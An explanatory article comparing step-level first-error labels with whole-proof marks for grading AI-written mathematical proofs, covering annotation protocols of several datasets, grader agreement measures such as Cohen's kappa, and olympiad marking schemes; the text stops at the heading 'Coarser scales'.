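# Judging AI-written mathematical proofs: locating the first wrong step or marking the whole proof

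## What are step labels and whole-proof marks?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted facts, in steps that a reader can check. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, for problems from school exercises to university courses and olympiads (competitions for the strongest secondary-school students). The best models do this well. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. But a high average doesn't show which proofs are wrong, so somebody still has to judge each one.

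A step label is a grader's verdict on whether one step of a proof is valid. Graders who label steps often stop at the first one that fails. A whole-proof mark is a single verdict on the complete proof, such as "pass" or "5 out of 7". The grader may be a mathematician or an automatic grader, meaning a language model that judges proofs (papers also call it a verifier, judge or critic).

### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

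Many mathematics problems have a short final answer, so a computer can check thousands of model solutions by comparing their answers with the known ones, without anyone reading the solutions. But a wrong method can give a right answer. A pupil who "cancels the sixes" in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same rule would turn 16/61 into 1. Models also make this kind of mistake. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check model solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level, and found invalid steps behind correct final answers at every level.

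Proofs usually can't be marked by checking a final answer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) that many proof problems don't have one. The question already contains the statement to prove, so good and bad attempts end with the same line. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which evaluated models on the 2025 USA olympiad, warned them in the prompt that stating the result was not enough and that they would lose marks for skipping important steps.

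One false assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument fail even when every later line is locally valid. Finding such an error requires reading the argument, because the error can be invisible on the surface (*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, 2026).

### The divisibility proof

Here is a short example, "the divisibility proof". The claim is that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime number p greater than 3. (For p = 5 the value is 24, for p = 7 it is 48, for p = 11 it is 120.)

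1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, and their product is divisible by 8.
3. One of p − 1, p, p + 1 is divisible by 3, so the product (p − 1)(p + 1) is divisible by 3.
4. If two numbers divide N, then their product divides N.
5. So 24 divides p² − 1.

The claim is true, and 8 and 3 do both divide p² − 1. But step 4 is false as a general rule, since 4 and 6 both divide 12 and their product, 24, does not. The rule holds when the two numbers share no factor larger than 1, as is the case for 8 and 3, but the proof doesn't state this condition. If 3 divides N, then N = 3k for some whole number k. If 8 also divides 3k, then it must divide k, because 8 and 3 have no common factor larger than 1, so N is a multiple of 24. Adding the missing condition to step 4 would repair the proof.

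The proof assistant Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference in it obeys formal rules. It can check only proofs written in its own formal language, so a translator, usually a language model, has to convert the prose first. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong, and both could happen with the divisibility proof. If the translator submits only the theorem, Lean may confirm it through a different proof, which doesn't show whether step 4 is correct. If the translator submits step 4 but adds the condition that the two numbers share no factor, Lean confirms a true statement that the proof does not contain. A faithful translation of step 4 would fail, but a person or a model would still have to read the prose to judge whether the translation is faithful.

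### Step labels and segmentation

A step is one numbered piece of a written solution, usually a paragraph, that the grader judges as a unit. Graders typically label a step "correct" or "incorrect", and some schemes also allow "neutral". A grader can label every step, which would give five labels for the divisibility proof, or record only the number of the first incorrect step (the step index), with "none" if every step passes. Zheng and colleagues count steps from 0 and write −1 for "none", while Wang and colleagues count from 1 and write "correct", so a first error in step 4 of the divisibility proof is recorded as 3 in the first format and 4 in the second.

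Labeling stops at the first error because labels on later steps have no settled meaning. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Step 5 of the divisibility proof presents the same problem, since it follows if step 4 is granted. Some graders apply a rule called error carried forward, which counts a step as correct if it is validly derived from an earlier wrong result. They would pass step 5, but graders who ask whether the proof has established step 5 would not. Recording only the first error avoids this choice, but it gives the same verdict whether the rest of the proof is sound or full of further mistakes.

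The model that wrote a solution can divide it into steps, or another model or a mechanical rule can do so. This division is called segmentation. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, keep the numbered tags where a solution has them and otherwise split it at blank lines, so that each paragraph becomes a step. Zheng and colleagues found blank lines too inconsistent, because some solutions fell into short, logically incomplete fragments and others packed several pieces of reasoning into one long paragraph. They therefore deleted all line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Even a sensible paragraph can contain several inferences, so Wang and colleagues treat a step as a unit of annotation, not necessarily a unit of logic, and have a model break it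 into smaller pieces of reasoning before checking anything.

The way a proof is divided into steps can change which step a grader reports as wrong. Suppose the writer had combined steps 3, 4 and 5 of the divisibility proof into one step. A grader who objects to the false rule and one who objects only to the conclusion drawn from it would both report an error in step 3, so they would seem to agree. With five separate steps, the first would report step 4 and the second step 5. Longer steps make graders more likely to agree but locate the error less precisely, which is a reason for caution when comparing agreement figures from datasets that divide proofs differently.

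### Whole-proof marks

The simplest whole-proof mark is pass or fail. The other common form is a whole number from 0 to 7, as at olympiads, which allows partial credit for progress in an incomplete or flawed proof. Graders often use a marking scheme, a list of what earns and loses marks for one problem. In Ospanov and colleagues' scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USA olympiad, which concerns the digits of a number, an initial closed-form expression for each digit is worth one point. Graders may also have a reference solution, a known correct proof to compare with. Ospanov and colleagues test automatic graders with and without these aids.

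Studies set different standards for passing a proof. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, were told to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points. A proof loses one point for a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, so it can still pass, but it fails if it calls a step trivial when the step is not obvious. Fang and colleagues use a stricter standard. Their annotators accept a proof with blemishes of style or notation but reject one with a "substantive error", such as a false statement or a missing hypothesis.

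For the divisibility proof, a plausible step verdict is "first error: step 4". A plausible mark is 6 out of 7, because the proof has the factorisation and both divisibility facts and loses one point for a single missing condition. Both verdicts are the author's own illustrations, not the results of a grading panel, and another competent grader might put the error in a different step or take off more points. Still, they show that the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proof. A 6 passes under the rule of *The Open Proof Corpus*, but the false statement in step 4 means rejection under the criteria of Fang and colleagues.

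A first-error label always implies a pass or a fail, because "none" is a pass and any index is a fail. This lets Wang and colleagues score an automatic grader twice on the same answers. Binary accuracy measures how often the grader separates valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy also requires the right step. However, a fail does not identify the first wrong step, and first-error labels and marks on the 0 to 7 scale cannot be converted into each other. A reader who sees only the 6 cannot tell where the proof lost the point, and one who sees only the index 4 cannot tell that a few words would fix the proof.

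### How to measure agreement between graders

A verdict is of limited use if a second grader would have given a different one. The simplest measure of consistency between graders is raw agreement, also called exact agreement, which is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 proofs.

| | Grader B: pass | Grader B: fail | Total |
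|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: pass | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grader A: fail | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 proofs, a raw agreement of 0.85. Some of that would arise even if neither had read a line. Chance agreement is an estimate of how much: keep each grader's own pass rate, but suppose that the passes fall at random. Both would then pass a proof with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 and both would fail it with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, which makes 0.50 together. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

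κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, suggest that kappa is often easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The two graders here disagree on 15% of proofs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

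The correction matters most when nearly all proofs get the same verdict. Suppose that on a harder set of 100 problems both graders pass 5 proofs and both fail 80, A alone passes 10, and B alone passes 5. Raw agreement is 0.85 again. But A now fails 85% of the proofs and B fails 90%, so chance agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78, and kappa drops to 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. The graders agree that most proofs are bad but hardly agree on which are good. To show this, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each verdict. A passes 15 proofs and B passes 10, an average of 12.5, and they both pass only 5, so agreement on passes is 5 / 12.5, or 40%. Agreement on fails is 80 / 87.5, or 91%.

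Step indices and 0 to 7 marks have more possible values than pass or fail, so two people are less likely to agree on them by chance. A five-step proof allows six first-error verdicts, counting "none", and the olympiad scale has eight marks. Two people choosing at random, with equal odds for every option, would match one time in six on the step index, one time in eight on the mark, and one time in two on pass or fail. Raw agreement of 60% is therefore respectable for step indices but poor for pass or fail.

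Plain kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so it treats a 6 against a 7 the same as a 0 against a 7. Researchers therefore also report how often two marks fall within one point of each other, and some, including Ospanov and colleagues, use quadratic weighted kappa. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that 0 against 7 counts 49 times as much as 6 against 7, and then compares the weighted total with the total expected by chance. Fang and colleagues report agreement within one step for step indices, but distance means less there because neighbouring steps can contain unrelated claims, and the number of steps between two objections depends on how the proof is split.

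With these measures, the comparison of step labels and whole-proof marks depends on three questions. Which verdict is a second competent grader more likely to repeat? Which gives more information about what the model got right and wrong? And which is better suited to ranking models, to checking a single proof, and to training the next model?

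## How do annotators find and record the first invalid step?

Annotators who label steps receive a problem and a solution split into numbered steps. They read from the top, decide whether each step is valid given what came before it, and record a verdict. At the first invalid step, they either stop or read on, depending on their instructions. If annotators disagree, someone has to settle the dispute or discard the solution. Four datasets from 2022 to 2026 follow this outline, but their makers gave annotators different definitions of an invalid step, so a first-error label of "step 4" means something slightly different in each.

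### The first major mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to label a model's solutions to grade-school word problems. They wanted the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and they had no reliable program for telling good steps from bad ones. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution with one step per line, and picked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step has a major mistake if the information in it is incorrect, or if it is impossible to reach the correct solution from there "without undoing that step".

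The second half of the definition covers steps that contain no false statement. Suppose a bus carries 40 passengers, half of them get off, and then 6 get on. If a solution begins with 40 + 6 = 46, the sum is correct, but the solution can reach the right answer, 26, only by subtracting the 6 again.

The annotator's choice of one step determines the label of every step. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step before the first major mistake "correct" and every step from that mistake onward "incorrect". If an annotator picks step 4 of the divisibility proof, steps 1 to 3 are labeled correct and steps 4 and 5 incorrect. The labels record whether the solution is correct so far, so a step after the mistake counts as incorrect even if it is right on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model's second step uses 55 instead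 of 65 for the total sold, and an annotator marked that step. The last step subtracts 65 from 120 and gets the right answer, but it is also labeled incorrect because it comes after the mistake.

The training set's 9,856 step labels all derive from 1,560 human judgments, one per solution, so the number of labels overstates the number of human decisions. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for an annotation program, describes the same shortcut. By default, one click on the first wrong step marks every earlier step as correct. Such a record doesn't show whether the annotator checked the earlier steps one by one or skimmed until something looked wrong.

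Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on four solutions for which three of the authors had agreed on the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 who got at least three right. They then gave 20% of the training problems to more than one annotator and removed all work by the four people whose agreement with the others was below 75%, which made up 21% of the original training data. Inspection showed that these annotators had mostly just made errors. For a smaller validation set, the authors settled the remaining disagreements themselves.

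This screening brings the labels close to the authors' idea of a major mistake, but it tests annotators only on clear cases, and unclear ones remained in the data. Every line counted as a step, so in one solution about counting fish, an annotator marked the blank line before the final answer as the first error. The authors write that they would have called the solution correct.

### PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, covers solutions to the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The model that wrote the solutions had extra training to put one step on each line, and annotators labeled each step positive, neutral or negative.

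Under the instructions in the paper's appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and fitting at that point in the solution, and any computation in it is easy to check. A positive step has all these qualities and also makes progress. Every other step is negative, so a true statement can get a negative label, for example if it skips a long calculation that the reader can't easily verify.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is technically valid but a poor idea. This conflicts with the definition in the appendix. A step that only restates the question is neutral by the appendix, because it is harmless and makes no progress, but it isn't ambiguous. A subtly misleading step is ambiguous, but it is hard to call reasonable, and unreasonable steps are negative by the appendix. The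 difference affects where the first error falls, because counting neutral steps as failures can move it earlier. Lightman and colleagues deliberately put off deciding how to count neutral steps until the labels were in use.

For example, one problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's solution has 16 steps. The annotator labeled the first two neutral, because they only state a plan, and the third negative, because it factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴, which is 320,000. Labeling ended there, after less than five minutes. The next ten steps have no labels, although they factorise 20! correctly without using the wrong result.

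Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution to avoid biasing annotators towards one route to the answer, and showed the answer because it can help annotators clear up their own misunderstandings. An annotator who sees that a solution ends in the wrong number also knows that it contains a mistake and can keep looking until they find it. Most proofs have no final number to compare, so the annotator must first decide whether there is a mistake.

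The collection had two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of the labels, annotators rated several possible continuations at each step and could write their own if all were negative. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. This was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. For the second phase, the researchers generated complete solutions in advance and ended the task at the first negative step. Over both phases, they collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control labels and those from tasks that annotators could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

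For the second phase, Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current reward model, because a reward model learns little from obvious mistakes. The reward model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions. The researchers selected them in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase were correct to the end, compared with 85.1% in the first. PRM800K is therefore a poor guide to how often models make mistakes, and its annotators mostly searched for errors that the reward model had already missed.

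For quality control, researchers took some problems and marked every step that an annotator could reasonably call incorrect. Some problems could have more than one such step, which implies that competent readers may place the first error differently. To enter the second phase, annotators had to label 30 of these problems and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. This is easier than reaching 75% exact agreement on a single step. The researchers mixed another 10 to 20 quality-control problems into each round and dropped annotators whose work became too poor. The paper describes no second reading for ordinary solutions, so a single annotator's choice became the label.

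Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first error. First, they wanted to compare reward models trained on step labels with those trained on one label per solution. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Labeling later steps as well would have given the models trained on step labels a bigger advantage. The second reason is annotator effort. They argue that, without a final answer to check, judging whether a solution is correct takes the same work as finding its first mistake.

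Neither reason implies that labels on later steps would be wrong or useless. The first matters only to someone running that comparison. The second holds only if any mistake makes a solution incorrect. A grader who forgives small mistakes has to read past the first one to check whether the rest of the argument works.

### A label on every step

For *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark for automatic graders, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025; published at ACL 2026) had annotators label every step. They took 80 problems from recent olympiads and asked three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to solve each problem once, putting every step inside its own pair of tags. They then discarded some responses, including those that packed the argument into a few dense steps, and kept 200. Annotators labeled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect.

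Annotators did not allow error carried forward, so they marked any step that built on a wrong result as incorrect. But a later step that didn't depend on the error could still be correct, so they had to work out which steps relied on which.

A small change to the divisibility proof shows how this differs from the two earlier datasets. Suppose step 2 claimed that (p − 1)(p + 1) is always divisible by 16, which is false for p = 5. Step 3, on divisibility by 3, doesn't use that claim. Step 4 is the false general rule, as before, and step 5 is the conclusion. The three sets of instructions would then lead to these labels:

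| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, second phase | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | positive | correct |
| 2 | incorrect | negative | incorrect |
| 3 | incorrect | no label | correct |
| 4 | incorrect | no label | incorrect |
| 5 | incorrect | no label | incorrect |

The first error is step 2 in every column. Only the last column shows that step 3 is sound and could survive in a repaired proof. That column gives steps 4 and 5 the same label, so it doesn't show that step 4 is false in its own right while step 5 fails because of earlier steps.

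Pandit and colleagues also required annotators to record every error, however minor, whereas Uesato and colleagues asked only about major mistakes. When a solution used a theorem, annotators had to check that the theorem's conditions were met and that the solution drew the right consequence from it. An omission was not automatically an error. For example, if a model wrote that case 2 follows by the same argument as case 1, annotators had to check whether the argument also worked for case 2, and the step passed if it did.

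Missing cases are awkward to record because the fault is something the model left out. The guidelines give the example of a proof about all real numbers that treats positive numbers as case 1 and negative numbers as case 2. If case 1 covers only positive whole numbers, annotators mark the step that states its conclusion and any later steps that depend on it. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, they mark its last step. The example happens to leave out zero, so under this rule the last step would be incorrect even if both cases were complete. Without the rule, an annotator might just as reasonably have chosen the step that announced the two cases. In such proofs, the index follows a convention and is weak evidence of where the model's reasoning went wrong.

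The work took far longer than it had for PRM800K. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, and the longest response took up to four hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solution, with a reminder that other approaches could be valid, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Three rounds of review followed the first annotation to resolve disagreements. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, had several people label each solution and discarded solutions on which too few agreed. Review keeps the hard cases in the dataset, but a reviewer who starts from someone else's labels may be less likely to disagree with them than someone who labels the solution independently.

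### The first fatal error

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that model-written proofs often contain small slips before the flaw that invalidates them, so an annotator who stops at the first slip records something trivial and may never reach the serious error. Their benchmark includes 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and the experts who labeled them had to distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. A fatal error breaks the overall argument or prevents it from reaching the desired conclusion. A recoverable error is a local fault, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification, that a minor correction would fix without changing the strategy.

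For each proof, the expert records the index of the first fatal error, the indices of any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining the verdict. Kong and colleagues call this "full-chain" annotation, although experts can stop listing errors after the first fatal one, which is a later stopping point than in PRM800K.

One of their examples is a proof that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. With steps counted from 0, step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for the direction perpendicular to the curve, an error the experts called recoverable. The fatal error is in step 9, the conclusion. The model had shown that a shortest curve must be a circle if one exists, but it never showed that one exists. An annotator who stopped at the first error of any size would have recorded step 5, which does contain an error but not the one that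 makes the proof fail.

Separating fatal from recoverable errors makes the index more informative but requires annotators to make another judgment. Step 4 of the original divisibility proof applies a rule that is false in general. Kong and colleagues list the invalid application of a theorem among their examples of fatal errors. But the step also fits their description of a recoverable error, because a few words would repair it without changing the proof's strategy. An annotator could therefore record the first fatal error as either step 4 or "none". Experts who were unsure in such cases had to flag them for discussion and adjudication.

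Under the annotation protocol, recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. But when Kong and colleagues test automatic graders, they count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, which brings back some of the strictness the labels were meant to avoid. Even if the experts had called step 4 recoverable, an automatic grader that accepted the divisibility proof would still have been marked wrong.

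### Machine predictions on the annotator's screen

The experts who worked for Kong and colleagues saw the proofs alongside several machine-written assessments, including predictions of the first wrong step. They were instructed not to trust these assessments by default and to base the label on their own reading.

A suggested answer can pull a person's judgment towards it even when they know it may be wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert might go to the predicted step, find a real flaw, and read the earlier steps less carefully than they otherwise would have. Or they might see an objection that could apply to either of two steps, such as a false rule and the conclusion drawn from it, and choose the predicted one. This second kind of influence would be very hard to detect afterwards, since a reviewer would find either choice defensible.

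The warning may have helped, but it doesn't show that the effect was absent. A direct test would hide the predictions from a random half of the experts and compare how often each half's labels match the predictions, but the annotation protocol includes no such comparison. There is some indirect evidence that the experts didn't simply copy the predictions. The group had used a model called Intern-S2-Preview-35B to select proofs that were difficult to judge, and when they later tested it as a grader, it accepted 251 proofs that are invalid according to the expert labels. But the experts may not have seen that model's predictions, and people can reject a machine's verdict on a whole proof and still follow its hint about which step to examine.

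Anchoring is therefore a bigger worry for the index of the first invalid step than for the decision that a proof fails. It would also inflate the scores of some automatic graders, because a model that makes the same predictions as those shown to annotators would match the expert labels more often than its ability warrants. Pandit and colleagues have a similar problem, since their annotators could also consult language models. Lightman and colleagues had earlier withheld the reference solution because they feared this kind of bias.

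### Design choices and their effects

In all four datasets, the model that writes the solution also divides it into steps. The datasets differ in most other design choices, and each choice affects what a label means.

| Choice | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who segments | Writing model, one step per line | Writing model, one step per line | Writing model, with tags; some responses with long, dense steps dropped | Writing model, with tags | Long steps make the index less precise, and stray line breaks can become steps |
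| Label set | First major mistake or none, converted to correct or incorrect | Positive, neutral, negative | Correct, incorrect | Fatal and recoverable errors | Ignoring small faults can move the index later; counting neutral steps as failures can move it earlier |
| Stop rule | First major mistake | First negative step (second phase) | None | First fatal error | An early stop saves time but can hide a more serious flaw |
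| Reference solution | Shown | Not shown, but final answer shown | Shown | Shown where available | A reference helps annotators find errors but may bias them against other methods; a known answer can reveal that an error exists |
| Later steps | All incorrect | No label | Incorrect if they contain or depend on an error | No record required | Determines whether "incorrect" describes the step itself or the solution up to that point |
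| Dispute rule | Annotators with low agreement removed; authors settle validation cases | Annotators screened against researchers' labels; no second reading described for ordinary solutions | Three rounds of review | Uncertain cases discussed and adjudicated | Removing annotators raises measured agreement; review and adjudication leave one label and hide the original disagreement |

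## How do graders mark a whole proof?

A grader who marks a whole proof has to read all of it, because a proof can still earn marks after its first error. The mark depends on both what the proof achieves and what is wrong with it. Experts who mark AI-written proofs take most of their methods from mathematical olympiads, including the 0-to-7 scale.

### The 0 to 7 scale

Graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA olympiad mark each problem from 0 to 7. Graders of the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, mark each problem from 0 to 10. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes Putnam problems in its collection of marked proofs and converts their marks to the 0 to 7 scale.

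*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave its expert graders a guideline with four marks: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for an attempt with nothing useful. A grader who follows this guideline mainly decides whether the proof essentially solves the problem, so a half-finished proof doesn't necessarily get half the points. The graders could also give any mark from 2 to 5 if they thought a proof deserved it.

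For the marks in between, graders need a marking scheme. A typical example is the scheme in *Proof or Bluff?* for the first problem of the 2025 USA olympiad, which is to prove that, if n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. Graders give 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound itself, and 1 for choosing a large enough n. They withhold the last point if the proof doesn't show that nᵏ has at most k digits. Nearly half the points are for one idea, the rewriting, so a contestant who does all the routine work but misses this idea can't score well.

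Olympiads also try to make marks consistent between graders. Ospanov and colleagues describe the intended standard as several graders, a marking scheme, and a way to reconcile different marks. Studies of AI-written proofs follow this standard to varying degrees.

### Marking up and marking down

A grader can mark up, starting from 0 and adding points for each milestone the proof reaches, or mark down, starting from 7 and deducting points for each fault. The two methods give the same score for a perfect proof and for an empty page, but they can differ for anything in between.

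Take an invented proof that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every positive whole number n.

1. n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1).
2. Of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1, at least one is even and one is divisible by 3, so 6 divides n⁵ − n.
3. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values of n⁵ − n are 0, 30, 240, 1020 and 3120. All of them are divisible by 5, and the pattern continues.
4. Since 6 and 5 have no common factor larger than 1, 30 divides n⁵ − n.

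The fault is in step 3, because five examples don't prove a claim about every n. However, these five are exactly the ones the proof needs, because the remainder of n⁵ − n on division by 5 depends only on the remainder of n, and the numbers from 1 to 5 cover all five possible remainders. Adding a sentence to explain this would complete the proof.

Suppose the marking scheme has these milestones:

| Milestone | Available | Marking up |
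|---|---|---|
| Factorises n⁵ − n | 1 | 1 |
| Proves divisibility by 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Proves divisibility by 5 for every n | 3 | 0 |
| Combines the two results | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

A grader who marks up finds no proof of divisibility by 5 and gives 4, while a grader who marks down deducts a point for one missing short sentence and gives 6. Both have read the proof correctly and agree on where the fault is, but they disagree about whether the writer has proved most of step 3 or has only noticed a pattern.

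Marking down tends to be more generous than marking up to a finished proof with a repairable fault, but less generous to an unfinished one. If the writer had stopped after step 2, a grader marking up would give 3 points for the factorisation and divisibility by 6. A grader marking down would have no complete proof to deduct from, and would probably give 1 point under Luong and colleagues' guideline.

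Many schemes combine the two. Ma and colleagues print one for the second problem of the 2025 USA olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme has four milestones:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for a counting argument that finds a shared zero coefficient
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients
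- 2 points for a lemma that such a polynomial can't have only real, distinct roots

The rubric also deducts 1 point for a minor gap, and it caps the score at 3 for a proof that stops after the counting argument and at 5 for a proof with a flawed lemma. Some observations, such as examples of specific polynomials, earn no points.

Even this much detail doesn't settle every mark, because the scheme doesn't define the difference between a partial proof of the lemma and a flawed one. A partial proof gets 1 point, so a solution that is otherwise perfect would get 6. But if the grader calls the same proof "flawed", the cap reduces the mark to 5.

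One fault can also affect several milestones. Ospanov and colleagues created flawed solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad by inserting errors into correct proofs and matching each error to a loss of marks. They penalised errors in the foundations of a proof more heavily, because a gap there usually loses marks on other milestones too. In the problem about digits, for example, if a solution mishandles base 2n, everything that follows has a faulty starting point. They note that MathArena's scheme for the 2026 USA olympiad similarly has deductions that apply across the whole proof. Under error carried forward, by contrast, work after a mistake can still earn full marks.

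### Who writes the marking scheme?

The USA olympiad doesn't publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the four judges for *Proof or Bluff?* wrote their own marking schemes, using solutions they had checked from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. All four had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Before marking, they practised on three problems from the 2024 olympiad to resolve ambiguities. They then marked 264 solutions, four from each of 11 models on each of six problems, and wrote down a reason whenever they gave partial credit.

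The researchers removed the models' names from the solutions, but five models joined after the first round of marking, and their solutions weren't fully anonymous. These five included the four highest-scoring models, which averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points out of 42. No other model averaged more than 2.0. Judges' expectations might have affected some marks, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

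Writing a marking scheme for each problem takes expert time, so Ma and colleagues had a model write them. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions, and they used it to develop an automatic grader, ProofGrader. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem with its reference solutions, and it listed what should earn marks, what should lose them, and what was too trivial to count. They chose this model after two experts compared schemes produced with different models and instructions, rating each from 0 ("completely incorrect") to 3 (as good as an expert's).

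The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. The other 15% or so may have been incomplete or badly balanced. This probably affected the marks less than the figure suggests, because the five graders had experience of the Putnam or national olympiads and were told to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. They could correct a poor scheme, but the mark then depended more on the individual grader and less on a shared standard.

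Luong and colleagues also supply a marking scheme for every problem in IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-level problems. The 30 "basic" problems are mostly reworded versions of existing ones, and the 30 "advanced" problems include 18 new ones written by IMO medalists. Automatic graders can also use the schemes, but the main results come from human experts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses the same set. IMO medalists, competition problem writers and mathematicians marked solutions from two systems built on Gemini models, without knowing where the solutions came from.

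### Pass or fail without a scheme

The 13 judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* marked 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems in four weeks. All had competed in the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They had no problem-specific marking schemes, only general rules and, where available, a reference solution. They marked each proof "correct" or "incorrect" with a short reason, and could highlight the sentences that decided their verdict. They could also abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

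Since the pass mark is equivalent to 5 out of 7, judges still have to estimate how serious a fault is. The rules divide omissions as follows:

| A small penalty | A fail |
|---|---|
| Skips a step that follows with little reasoning or calculation | Calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious |
| Makes a small computational mistake that is easy to fix | Leaves out a long algebraic calculation, even if it describes the method |
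| Misses a special case that is easy to settle | Generalises from a pattern without proving it |
| | Cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online |

The rule on "trivial" steps is strict because the researchers had told the models not to skip steps or call them trivial. Judges were therefore to assume that a model that did so couldn't derive the step. A grader might give the benefit of the doubt to a human contestant who leaves out a routine argument to save time, but the rule doesn't allow this for models.

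The judges accept a cited theorem if it is easy to find, and any theorem with a Wikipedia article qualifies. The models' instructions included the same test but also prohibited results from papers that wouldn't be taught at school or early in a university course. A model that cited Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a Wikipedia article but a proof far beyond an introductory course, would satisfy the judges' rule but break its own instructions.

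The rules also don't settle whether the invented proof about n⁵ − n passes. The proof relies on the claim that "the pattern continues" without proving it, which is a fail. But the missing argument is one sentence long, so a judge could also treat it as a skipped step that needs little reasoning and pass the proof. Allowing only two verdicts simplifies the form but doesn't remove the disagreement between marks of 4 and 6.

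After the judges had marked several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them summaries written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Each summary listed up to four possible problems with the proof but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries helped them find errors faster and more accurately. They could also have anchored the judges' judgment, like the machine predictions shown to the experts who worked for Kong and colleagues.

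To check for this, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers were also changing the mix of problems, partly by adding harder ones, which could have hidden a small effect.

### Coarser scales

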